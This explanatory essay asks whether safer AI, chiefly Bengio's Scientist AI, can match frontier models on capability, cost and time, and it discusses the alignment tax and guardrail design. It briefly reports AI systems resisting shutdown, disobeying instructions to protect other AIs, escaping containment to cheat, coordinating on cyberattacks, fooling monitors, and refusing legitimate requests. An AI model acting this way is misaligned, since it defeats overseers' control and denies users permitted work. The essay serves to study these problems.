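# Can safer AI match frontier systems in capability and cost?

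## What it means for safer AI to be competitive

In AI safety research, a safer AI system counts as competitive if it can roughly match the capability and cost of the less safe system that people would otherwise build or buy. A developer who builds nothing causes no catastrophe, as Evan Hubinger (2020) pointed out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, but also doesn't change what everyone else builds. He therefore judges each proposal on both whether the system would be safe and whether it could compete. Safer systems have to compete with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because the frontier changes as new models are released.

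### How developers make frontier models

Developers make frontier models in two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but a helpful answer is only one of many plausible continuations, and such models are hard to steer. Developers therefore follow with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well. The score may depend on which answers people prefer or on whether the model completed a task. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recalled in an interview recorded in April 2026 that the models of a year or two earlier had broad knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page. It took a lot of extra training to turn them into useful agents, AI systems that choose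 and take actions to reach a goal.

His guest was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero. Bengio thinks both stages of training leave a model with goals that nobody chose. He thinks a model picks up the human drive for self-preservation from text people wrote, and learns from RL to seek rewards, sometimes in ways its developer didn't want.

Developers can make such a model safer in roughly three ways. They can change its training, usually by fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. They can leave the model unchanged and add checks around it, such as a guardrail that estimates the harm an output or action could do and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Or they can train a different kind of system from the start. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a network trained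 to estimate how probable statements about the world are, and sees a use for it in all three approaches.

Each approach adds costs at a different time. Retraining costs money once, before release, and may permanently remove some of the model's ability. A guardrail runs on every request, so it adds to the cost of each one. A new design might cost little extra once it works but take a long time to develop.

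### The alignment tax

The extra burden of building safer AI is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term in setting out what developers can do about it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on that forum, defines it as what developers must spend or give up to build an aligned AI system, beyond what an unaligned one would require. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want of it. The tax includes money, developers' time, extra computing and lost performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If it is total, aligning the system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

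Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. Companies and governments can be willing to bear it, holding a system back until it is aligned, whatever they lose by doing so. Or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding more efficient ways to align those already in use. Scientist AI is an attempt to reduce the tax, ideally to zero.

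The size of the alignment tax depends on the baseline, which people often leave unstated. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike notes that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to raw pretrained models of similar size. The tax was therefore negative relative to the raw models. But customers today choose between two finished products, both trained to be helpful, so the tax that matters commercially is the gap between those products.

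### Performance, cost and date

A single figure also doesn't show how the safer system falls short. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, each a matter of degree. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs less than they do to build or operate, and date-competitive if people can create it sooner than its rivals or not much later.

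He wanted the distinctions because different things matter in different futures, and he sketched three as illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, a single project's AI begins to improve extremely fast while its costs collapse, giving that project a decisive advantage over everyone else. Timing then decides nearly everything, so a competing project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In the second, AI agents spread through the economy over several decades with nobody in charge. A few months' delay hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of ability and price win. In the third, powerful factions spend most of a decade scheming against each other. Each needs the cleverest AI adviser it can get, and price is a minor concern.

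In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *three kinds of competitiveness*, one reader (Christiano, judging by the replies) preferred to combine performance and cost into a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because a developer can usually trade one for the other. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate varies too much. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the slow economic scenario, and as much as cutting it to one percent in the scenario with scheming factions.

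Two months after Kokotajlo's post, Hubinger divided competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could carry out the training without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system, if the proposal succeeds, would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction but calls the first kind "implementation competitiveness".

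The two schemes line up fairly well. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers Kokotajlo's cost and date, because expensive training and slow training both reduce a lead, and both schemes include performance. They differ in a couple of places, though. Hubinger's performance test assumes that the proposal works, so a design that would be excellent if training went to plan, but turns out mediocre in practice, passes his test and fails Kokotajlo's.

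Running costs don't fit well either, because a test of whether a team can afford training leaves them out. Kokotajlo noticed this but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the cost of creating a system to matter far more than the cost of operating it in deciding who controls the future. A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* argued that a developer can sustain a high building cost more easily than a high running cost. The commenter seems right about products that companies sell by the request, as the arithmetic below shows.

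Leike independently arrived at a division close to Kokotajlo's, into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. He counts running costs under the performance tax, which he suggests measuring by the extra computing a model needs per use to match its rival.

| What the safer system loses | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
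| Money before release | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| Money on each use | Cost | No clear place | Performance tax, as extra computing |
| Time before release | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment tax |

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, scores 80 on the test its customers care about, and comes out in January. Three safer systems compete with it. The first matches its score and release date but costs $1.2 billion to train. The second matches its cost and release date but scores 74. The third matches its cost and score but comes out nine months later.

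The costly system's developer must either charge more to recover the extra $200 million or have that much less to spend on its next model. Suppose each model answers 10 billion requests in its lifetime, and each request takes 10 cents of computing to serve. The rival then breaks even at 20 cents a request, half for training and half for serving, while the costly system needs 22 cents, or 10% more. Leike thinks even a 10% gap might be prohibitive in a market like this one, where customers can easily switch models.

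Customers who care about those six points choose the rival over the weaker system, since both sell at the same price. The developer can try to make up the difference by running the model twice on every request and keeping the better answer. This works only if a person or program can tell which answer is better. It also doubles the computing per answer, which Leike would count as a 100% tax, and here raises the break-even price from 20 cents to 30.

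The late system's only flaw is its delay. In October it matches a model from January, and by then the rival has had nine months of customers and revenue and may have released a successor. A nine-month delay is plausible. Leike says the alignment work on GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT, took OpenAI about that long, though by the time he wrote, the company could produce a pretty good model within three months. Whether a developer can survive such a delay depends on its lead, which is why Hubinger included the lead in his definition. A developer a year ahead of the field could survive it, but one only two months ahead would at least lose first place.

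### Where the costs fall

As a model's use grows, extra training costs put it at less of a disadvantage and extra serving costs put it at more of one, because the one-off cost of training is spread over more requests. If each model in the example answers 100 billion requests instead of 10 billion, the costlier system breaks even at 11.2 cents per request against the rival's 11, a gap of less than 2%. If the same 20% increase applies to serving instead of training, as it might with a guardrail, the gap is again 10% at 10 billion requests but rises to about 18% at 100 billion, or 13 cents against 11.

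Developers can limit the extra computing that safety requires by using it only on the requests that need it. If one request in ten needs four attempts and the rest need one, average computing rises by 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case because he counts the first attempt as extra.) Some one-off costs also hardly grow with the size of the model. Leike guessed, very roughly, that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort. But he warned that at some point more capable models will need different techniques, and the old work will no longer carry over.

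Refusing useful requests also makes a system less competitive, even though its price doesn't reflect this. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, though Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Developers can adjust how much a guardrail refuses by changing its threshold for harm, but a lower threshold blocks more harmless requests along with more dangerous ones. Standard tests can miss these refusals entirely, so a system could match its rival's score and still refuse legitimate requests from paying customers.

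Engineering delay can also make safer AI less competitive. Aligning a model of the InstructGPT generation meant collecting prompts and example answers, fine-tuning on them, collecting people's comparisons between answers, training a second model to predict those comparisons, running RL against it, and having people evaluate the result. Most of these steps had to wait for the one before, and each needed its own debugging. More money speeds up only some of this work. A new design risks further delay because its inventors may still lack an idea they need, and they can't plan when they will have it.

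### Who does the comparing

A developer has to compare systems using forecasts, before the safer one exists, and it gives the most weight to training cost and its own lead over rivals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies believe they would fall out of the race if they put safety first, and that this belief is rational from each company's position. Leike argues that even a developer with no rivals would have reasons to avoid a heavy alignment tax, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version.

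Customers see only the finished product and its price. Those with easy tasks may not notice the difference between a score of 74 and a score of 80, but those whose business depends on hard tasks will switch to the better model. Customers also bear the same share of the catastrophic risk whichever model they buy, so they have little reason to pay extra for safety that protects everybody.

Governments could in principle tolerate a larger tax than either, since a government can impose it on every company in its territory at once and no domestic rival gains. But foreign competition limits how large a tax they will tolerate. Bengio says governments hold back from regulating because they fear giving other countries an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI would make regulation much easier.

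The acceptable tax on safer AI is highest when the system is not being sold. Leike considers a laboratory that uses AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the development budget of the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. He thinks a performance tax of ten times, or even a hundred, could be acceptable for such work. Delay is less acceptable, because alignment research has to keep pace with the models it is meant for.

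### The dispute over Scientist AI

Bengio's claim covers all three kinds of competitiveness. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than a current model, since only the training objective and the processing of the data would change. He expects it to be more capable with the same data and computing power, because it would reason better. He also thinks the design is close enough to current ones that building it won't take a decade. Wiblin's 2026 summary of the interview says critics expect the approach to prove less technically solid in practice. They also argue that the leading models improve so quickly, and are so expensive to catch up with, that Scientist AI may come too late to make a difference.

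## How Bengio's Scientist AI would be trained

Bengio designed Scientist AI around his view that both stages of current training, imitating people and then earning their approval, can give a model unintended goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from the model's answers. It ranges from telling users what they want to hear to more serious forms, such as deception and resistance to shutdown.

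Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on pretraining, since companies work so hard at using RL to make models pursue goals. Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It's hard to see what reward that would earn, but people protect others like themselves, so he suspects the behaviour comes from human text. His more recent blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated on goals nobody gave them, including cyberattacks. These incidents fit his diagnosis, but they don't show which stage of training caused them. He concedes that nobody can be sure the companies' current fixes will fail.

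If both stages are at fault, removing RL isn't enough, and what the model learns from text also has to change. Bengio and his colleagues first proposed a way to do this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their 2026 paper turns the proposal into definitions, requirements and theorems.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from the same raw text as current models, but a program would first rewrite every item in one of two forms. The researchers call this step contextualization. Most text would become communication acts, which record that someone said something, along with the source, venue and date. A much smaller share would become factual statements, a form reserved for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven theorems. If the right form is unclear, the program should record a communication act.

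Text that is neither true nor false also fits this scheme. "Hello!" isn't a claim, but the statement that Bengio said "Hello!" is either true or false. Similarly, people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that a particular person said torture is wrong.

The verified facts don't have to cover every subject. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they are mainly meant to teach the network how a statement about the world differs from a statement about what somebody said. People can then use the factual form to ask about politics or psychology, where verified facts are scarce. He thinks a small percentage of errors among the facts would make little difference, but that the method wouldn't work without any verified facts.

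Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but don't give a finished algorithm, and the missing part doesn't look trivial. When a newspaper quotes a politician who is quoting a scientist, the program has to determine whose claim it is. A measurement in a journal article is, strictly speaking, a claim by the researchers who reported it, so the program also needs a rule for when a report is reliable enough to record as fact.

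### The flat Earth, step by step

In the paper's example, the raw text includes the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized record is true even though the claim is false, because it states only that the FAQ made this claim in 2025.

A simpler record might be that the society said the Earth is flat. During training, the network has to explain this record, and the design forces it to consider "the Earth is flat", written in the factual form, as a possible explanation. The record doesn't settle whether that statement is true, so its truth is a latent variable, which the network has to infer because nobody has observed it, by assigning the statement a probability. The network can also consider other explanations, such as that the society's members share a false belief for social reasons.

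Scientist AI should arrive at the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting with an initial probability, called the prior, and updating it on all the data by the rules of probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives.

Suppose the network initially assigns a 50% probability to the Earth being flat. A flat-Earth society would call the Earth flat almost regardless of its actual shape, say with probability 99% if it is flat and 98% if it is round, so its claim raises the network's probability only to 50.3%. If the network is then given a verified measurement whose result had a 99% chance of occurring on a round Earth and a 1% chance on a flat one, the probability falls to about 1%. A second independent measurement of the same quality lowers it to about 0.01%.

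If a thousand pages make the same claim, a single hypothesis can predict them all, namely that members of a group repeat its doctrine. Once that hypothesis has a high probability, more copies change very little. If the network instead treated the pages as independent, they would add up to strong evidence for the claim. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that a model trained on it in the usual way would repeat the claim, while one trained on contextualized text would only learn more about the people who make it. Wiblin objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still pick up false beliefs and biases that most people share.

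A user (or software acting for the user) can ask about the Earth's shape by entering "the Earth is flat" in the factual form, and the network returns a probability near zero. If the user wants to know what the society claims, they enter "the society's FAQ says the Earth is flat" and get a probability near one. An ordinary language model has no separate form for the two questions, so its answer may depend on which kind of speaker it is imitating.

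This works only if the factual form still means that a statement is true in subjects where the network has seen few verified facts. It could instead come to mean something like "reputable sources say". The two meanings give the same answer about the shape of the Earth but different answers wherever reputable sources are wrong, which is where an honest predictor would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many records, including paraphrases, translations and measurements, and so compresses the data better. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in form.

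### The Predictor and the Explainer

The network that returns these probabilities is the Predictor. To keep the safety argument intact, developers would start it from random weights instead of adapting an existing language model. They would then train it by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss is zero only if every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. This property defines the loss, and the exact formula is left to a concrete design. The prior is meant to be broad and to favour hypotheses with short descriptions, a version of Occam's razor.

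No computer could calculate the posterior exactly, because that would mean weighing every possible explanation of all the data. A second learned component, the Explainer, makes the problem manageable by proposing a small set of relevant hidden statements. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system can average its answer over several such sets. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. If the Predictor assigns the steps high probability, it can then give the conjecture a much higher probability than in a quick first estimate.

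The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a misleading argument does little damage if the Predictor gives its steps low probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. People can also read the steps, and the final answer depends on the probabilities the Predictor assigns to them. In current models, by contrast, the written reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

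### The scaffold and the guardrail

The Predictor only returns numbers. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, puts a user's question into the right form, calls the Predictor and decides whether to release the answer. Before releasing anything, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It asks for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out, and for the probability of the same harm if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. (The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*.)

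Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system doesn't answer and 0.3% if it does. Answering then raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. For the question about the Earth's shape, the two probabilities would be almost identical, so the system would answer.

People choose the threshold and describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio considers this an advantage over approaches that need a mathematical definition of harm, because he thinks nobody can write one for anything involving human society. If a description of harm has several plausible readings, the Predictor should spread its probability over them. A dangerous reading then raises the estimated risk and makes a refusal more likely.

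### Consequence invariance

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If voters trusted an AI enough, either candidate could win an election because the AI predicted it. A system rewarded for future accuracy could learn to choose whichever prediction made later questions easier to answer. In Bengio's extreme example, an oracle causes everyone's death because a world without people is easier to predict.

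Bengio wants to prevent this with consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after it is released. RL breaks this rule whenever it scores a model on the results of its actions. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of records that existed before training began. Developers couldn't even choose between saved versions of the network based on how well they did in use. They could add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as more records for the Predictor to explain.

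The rule still allows the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In training, it answers questions such as "if the system answered 70%, what would happen next?" The loss depends on how close its forecast is to the posterior, not on whether the outcome would be good or bad. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. When there are several forecasts that would each come true if given, the scaffold chooses among them by criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm.

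Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version of the rule with a toy example. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop a predictor from steering the marker. It could drive the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is left of 10 and 25% whenever the marker is right of 10. But a consequence-invariant predictor must treat futures that were equally likely beforehand in the same way. Because left and right are symmetric in this example, any pull towards 10 must come with an equal pull towards −10, which rules out this strategy.

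A strategy that steers the marker to zero is its own mirror image, so the rule permits it. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also applies the rule to the training process rather than to every network produced along the way, because a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors. It needs a separate argument that none of those networks is likely to be dangerous.

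### The safety bound

Theorem 5.26 of the paper provides that argument. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it, guardrail included, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. It then groups all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

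probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks have random weights. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Assuming such a *C* exists, the proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The paper argues that *C* is small because training favours the dangerous networks only through accidental correlations. It also argues that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the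 share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is much of what makes a tiny *R* seem plausible, and a neural network's errors often share a cause. A network that fails to recognise slow manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. The dangerous share might then be closer to 1% than to the figure in the example. The paper accepts that the rarity it relies on can disappear if dangerous errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot with little effect on its loss.

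Bengio's spoken version of the argument sounds stronger than it is. He told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. But random networks are mostly harmless because they are incompetent. The paper openly states that the theorem requires something stronger, that dangerous networks are rare among random networks with the same loss as the trained one. A random network that happened to predict that well would be quite competent.

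The safety case also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the prior to produce harmful predictions, and that the guardrail is adequate when the Predictor matches the posterior perfectly. The second condition could fail because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a perfectly trained Predictor will miss it and still count as safe.

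The paper excludes deliberate misuse, honest errors from too little data or computing, hostile queries designed to fool the system, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of one. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describing it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. That description seems right. LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may hold for the Predictor but not for the whole product, because a guardrail that withholds answers will sometimes withhold useful ones.

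### From guardrail to agent

Bengio first intends to use the Predictor as a guardrail around agents that other companies have already built, where it would judge actions instead of answers. It doesn't need its own goals to do this. Companies already use monitors, but Bengio thinks a smart agent can fool a small monitor, while a monitor as capable as the agent is usually another agentic model that might be dishonest itself.

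It is less clear how capable the guardrail must be. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In the 2026 interview he said it needs less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. That may be optimistic for some kinds of harm, since judging whether an expert's code hides an attack takes much of the expert's knowledge.

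The guardrail's theory also covers outside agents least well. An agent trained separately by RL could learn which actions the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that searches through a million harmful actions will find about 100 that pass. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

In the longer term, Bengio proposes building the agent from the Predictor itself. The scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on the results. The same network would propose actions and estimate their harm, so developers could keep the search for good actions away from cases where its harm estimates are unreliable. To make this possible, the network would also have to estimate how reliable each of its answers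 is. He says the mathematics behind the Predictor can be extended to this agent, but the agent is outside the scope of the 2026 paper, so the published safety case doesn't cover the version that would compete most directly with today's agents.

### Could the Predictor still be dangerous?

Critics question whether predictors and agents are as distinct as the design requires. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. But a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player once someone made the moves it rated highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it isn't. They claim only that nothing in training makes the Predictor's answers depend on what people will do with them. An agent pursuing some outcome would change its answer if people planned to react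 differently.

Critics also doubted the 2025 paper's claim that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness, since a system that forms hypotheses about everything will presumably form some about itself. The 2026 design largely abandons this claim, because the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The Predictor's safety therefore has to come from having no reason to exploit what it knows about itself.

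Errors in the Predictor's model of the world could also have the same effect as goals. Imagine that it consistently overestimates how much good comes from giving AI systems more computing power. People who followed its advice would keep building data centres as if the Predictor wanted them to, even though it had no hidden goal and never misreported its estimates. The authors reply that isolated mistakes won't sustain a harmful plan and that coordinated ones are rare. But a consistent bias is already coordinated, so this reply works only if such biases are as rare as the authors hope. The safety case doesn't cover biases that come from too little data.

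An older argument holds that good predictors tend to become agents. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions based on their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The other side replies that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by trapping an agent in a box and asking it questions.

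Training a network to fit past data removes the reward for steering the future, but the network might still develop goal-seeking machinery because this helps it predict people who plan. Bengio and colleagues answer that, whatever happens inside the network, it can cause the kind of harm they consider only by departing from the posterior in a coordinated way, which the loss penalises. But a hidden goal would make coordination easy, because a single mechanism could produce thousands of matching errors. A more detailed version of their bound includes a term for how far random initialisation favours dangerous networks. They give a reason to think this term could be favourable, but they do not measure it.

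A hidden goal would matter less if people could reliably find out what the network represents internally, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI helps because its hidden statements are in ordinary language, so people can ask about any of them in the factual form. But the network could still hold information that is never expressed in words, and the authors say they have only partly solved the problem.

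The design thus guards better against goals that training would reward than against goals or blind spots that arise by accident. Experiments can partly test whether the accidental kind is rare, though neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. The authors suggest training from many random starting points and searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would prove little. If researchers checked 1,000 randomly drawn networks and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%.

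## Whether an honest predictor could be as capable

Even if Scientist AI turned out to be safe, it could be too weak to replace frontier systems. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as having three components, each a matter of degree: what a system can do in the world, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to limit the first two while increasing intelligence as far as possible. It isn't obvious that this is possible, because people and machines learn a lot by trying things and seeing what happens.

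Bengio's claim that Scientist AI would be at least as capable as a standard model with the same data and computing power depends on four premises:

- A model that explains its data by underlying causes copes better with new situations.
- Reasoning made of separate, checkable steps beats free-form written reasoning.
- Records of what other agents did, and what happened next, can replace learning by trial and error.
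- Asking a good predictor the right questions turns it into a good agent.

If modeling causes and reasoning in checkable steps help as much as Bengio hopes, Scientist AI will predict better than current models. But even to match them at carrying out tasks, it needs the premises about records and questioning to be true.

### Accuracy is not competitiveness

LawZero claims that accuracy and safety go together, and the paper attributes both to bringing the Predictor close to the Bayesian posterior. This claim does not imply that the safe system will perform as well as its rivals. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on separate premises about how well a network can approximate the posterior and whether it understands the statements it judges.

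The paper also uses "accurate" in a technical sense. An accurate Predictor approaches the posterior, reads statements as people intend them, and is rarely confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. For example, at a tolerance of 10%, an answer of 96% counts as a failure if the posterior is 85%. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof takes only two lines because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and it doesn't establish how quickly. The proof would still hold if the Predictor needed a thousand times as much computing as a frontier model to converge.

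The paper's most direct claim about capability is that the new data format loses no information. The Predictor could recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities by judging statements such as "the next word in this document is 'round'". The paper concludes that a Predictor close to its target would keep the predictive power of a standard model with the same architecture, data and computing. It treats getting that close as an engineering requirement and doesn't test it. This may well be harder than ordinary pretraining, since the Predictor also has to judge hidden statements for which nobody has the answer.

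### Explaining data by its causes

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models generalise better when they exploit the causal structure of the world, because how things look changes more than how they work. For example, the laws of physics stay the same in a city the model has never seen. His paper formalises this as a requirement that future events follow mechanisms that already operated in the past.

A hypothetical hospital shows the advantage of modeling cause and effect. It has 1,000 patients with severe illness and 1,000 with mild illness, and a drug that halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones, so 17% of treated patients die, against 16% of untreated patients. If the hospital gave everyone the drug, a model that had learned only these death rates would predict that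 17% would die, while one that had learned the drug's effect would predict 12.5%, which is correct.

But if the records leave out how ill each patient was, they fit two explanations equally well. Either the drug does slight harm, or it helps but doctors give it to sicker people. More records of the same kind won't settle which is right, but an experiment that assigned the drug at random would. Some critics conclude that a system that never acts can't learn causes.

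A Predictor can learn about cause and effect from written records, which include the results of a huge number of experiments. They also include everyday claims that one thing caused another, and these are usually right. The Predictor can also use the fact that causes come before their effects, a restriction the paper builds into its causal models. It will be weakest where nobody has run the experiment yet, which includes much of the science that people would most like AI to do.

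In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem that seems to support Bengio. It concerns an agent making a decision in an environment that can change in many ways. For simplicity, they assumed that the decision affects how well the agent does but not the rest of the environment. If the agent's choices stay close to optimal across a wide enough range of changes, someone who sees those choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The model is more accurate when the choices are closer to optimal.

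*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends earlier work to goals that take many steps. An agent that reliably achieves a wide range of such goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and longer goals require a more accurate model. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need such a model.

Both theorems show what an agent must know if it already performs well. They don't show that training a network to explain a fixed body of text will produce the same knowledge, or do so more cheaply than RL. They may even weaken Bengio's claim that Scientist AI would have an advantage. To the extent that today's agents handle unfamiliar situations well, they should already have reasonable causal models of those situations, so Scientist AI would be more capable only if its training produced better ones.

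### Reasoning in checkable steps

Current frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bengio objects that nothing forces this reasoning to be a valid argument, so a model can produce plausible nonsense that tends to pass the tests used in training. In Scientist AI, the probabilities the Predictor gives the Explainer's separate statements would have to be consistent with one another. If it gives one statement a probability of 90%, and a second statement 90% assuming the first is true, it can't consistently give the second less than 81% overall. Training penalises answers that break such rules.

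Checked reasoning probably gives Scientist AI less of an advantage in mathematics and programming than it seems to, because competing models are also trained on checked work there. Outside checkers can already verify formal proofs and the outputs of programs, and Bengio notes that companies use this data to train current models to reason.

In history or business strategy there is no outside checker, so the Predictor has to check its own steps. Requiring the steps to be consistent would catch contradictions, but not mistakes that agree with one another. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being right. A model trained with RL can learn to go back to a step that looks wrong, because this leads to more correct answers. The Explainer might learn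 to do this too as it learns which proposals explain the data well, but LawZero hasn't shown that it does.

Some abilities are also hard to put into true-or-false statements. A designer can see that a page looks cluttered without being able to list the reasons. The Predictor can still answer such questions without the Explainer, but then it loses the advantage the steps were supposed to give it.

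Bengio's argument gives good reason to expect more trustworthy reasoning, but weaker reason to expect reasoning that succeeds more often, because companies already train their models' free-form reasoning for success.

### Tool AI against agent AI

Gwern Branwen made the classic case against systems like Scientist AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that tool AIs, which only supply information and leave decisions to people, would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful because nobody has to approve and carry out each action. They also become better at thinking, because a system that learns to choose good actions can apply the same skill to choosing what to study, how long to think, which tools to call and how to improve its own design.

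A learner that chooses its own experiments can need far fewer of them. Suppose the task is to find the temperature at which a reaction starts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. With temperatures picked at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 results. If it can pick each temperature itself, ten experiments are enough, because it can halve the remaining range every time.

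Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can stay passive while the scaffold around it searches, runs programs and looks things up. A learned component can even choose the tool calls, as long as its training defines success as a better approximation to the posterior and not as some effect on the world. Their rules leave Scientist AI with more of Branwen's advantages than the word "tool" suggests:

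| What an agent can learn to choose | Whether Scientist AI can do it |
|---|---|
| Which ideas to consider before answering | Yes, through the Explainer |
| Which searches and tools to use | Yes, if success means a more accurate answer |
| How to set up its own training | Only by comparing results on the fixed training records |
| Which experiments to run | Yes, through an agent built around the Predictor |
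| How to act, given how its own past actions turned out | Not within a training run, though a later run can include the records |

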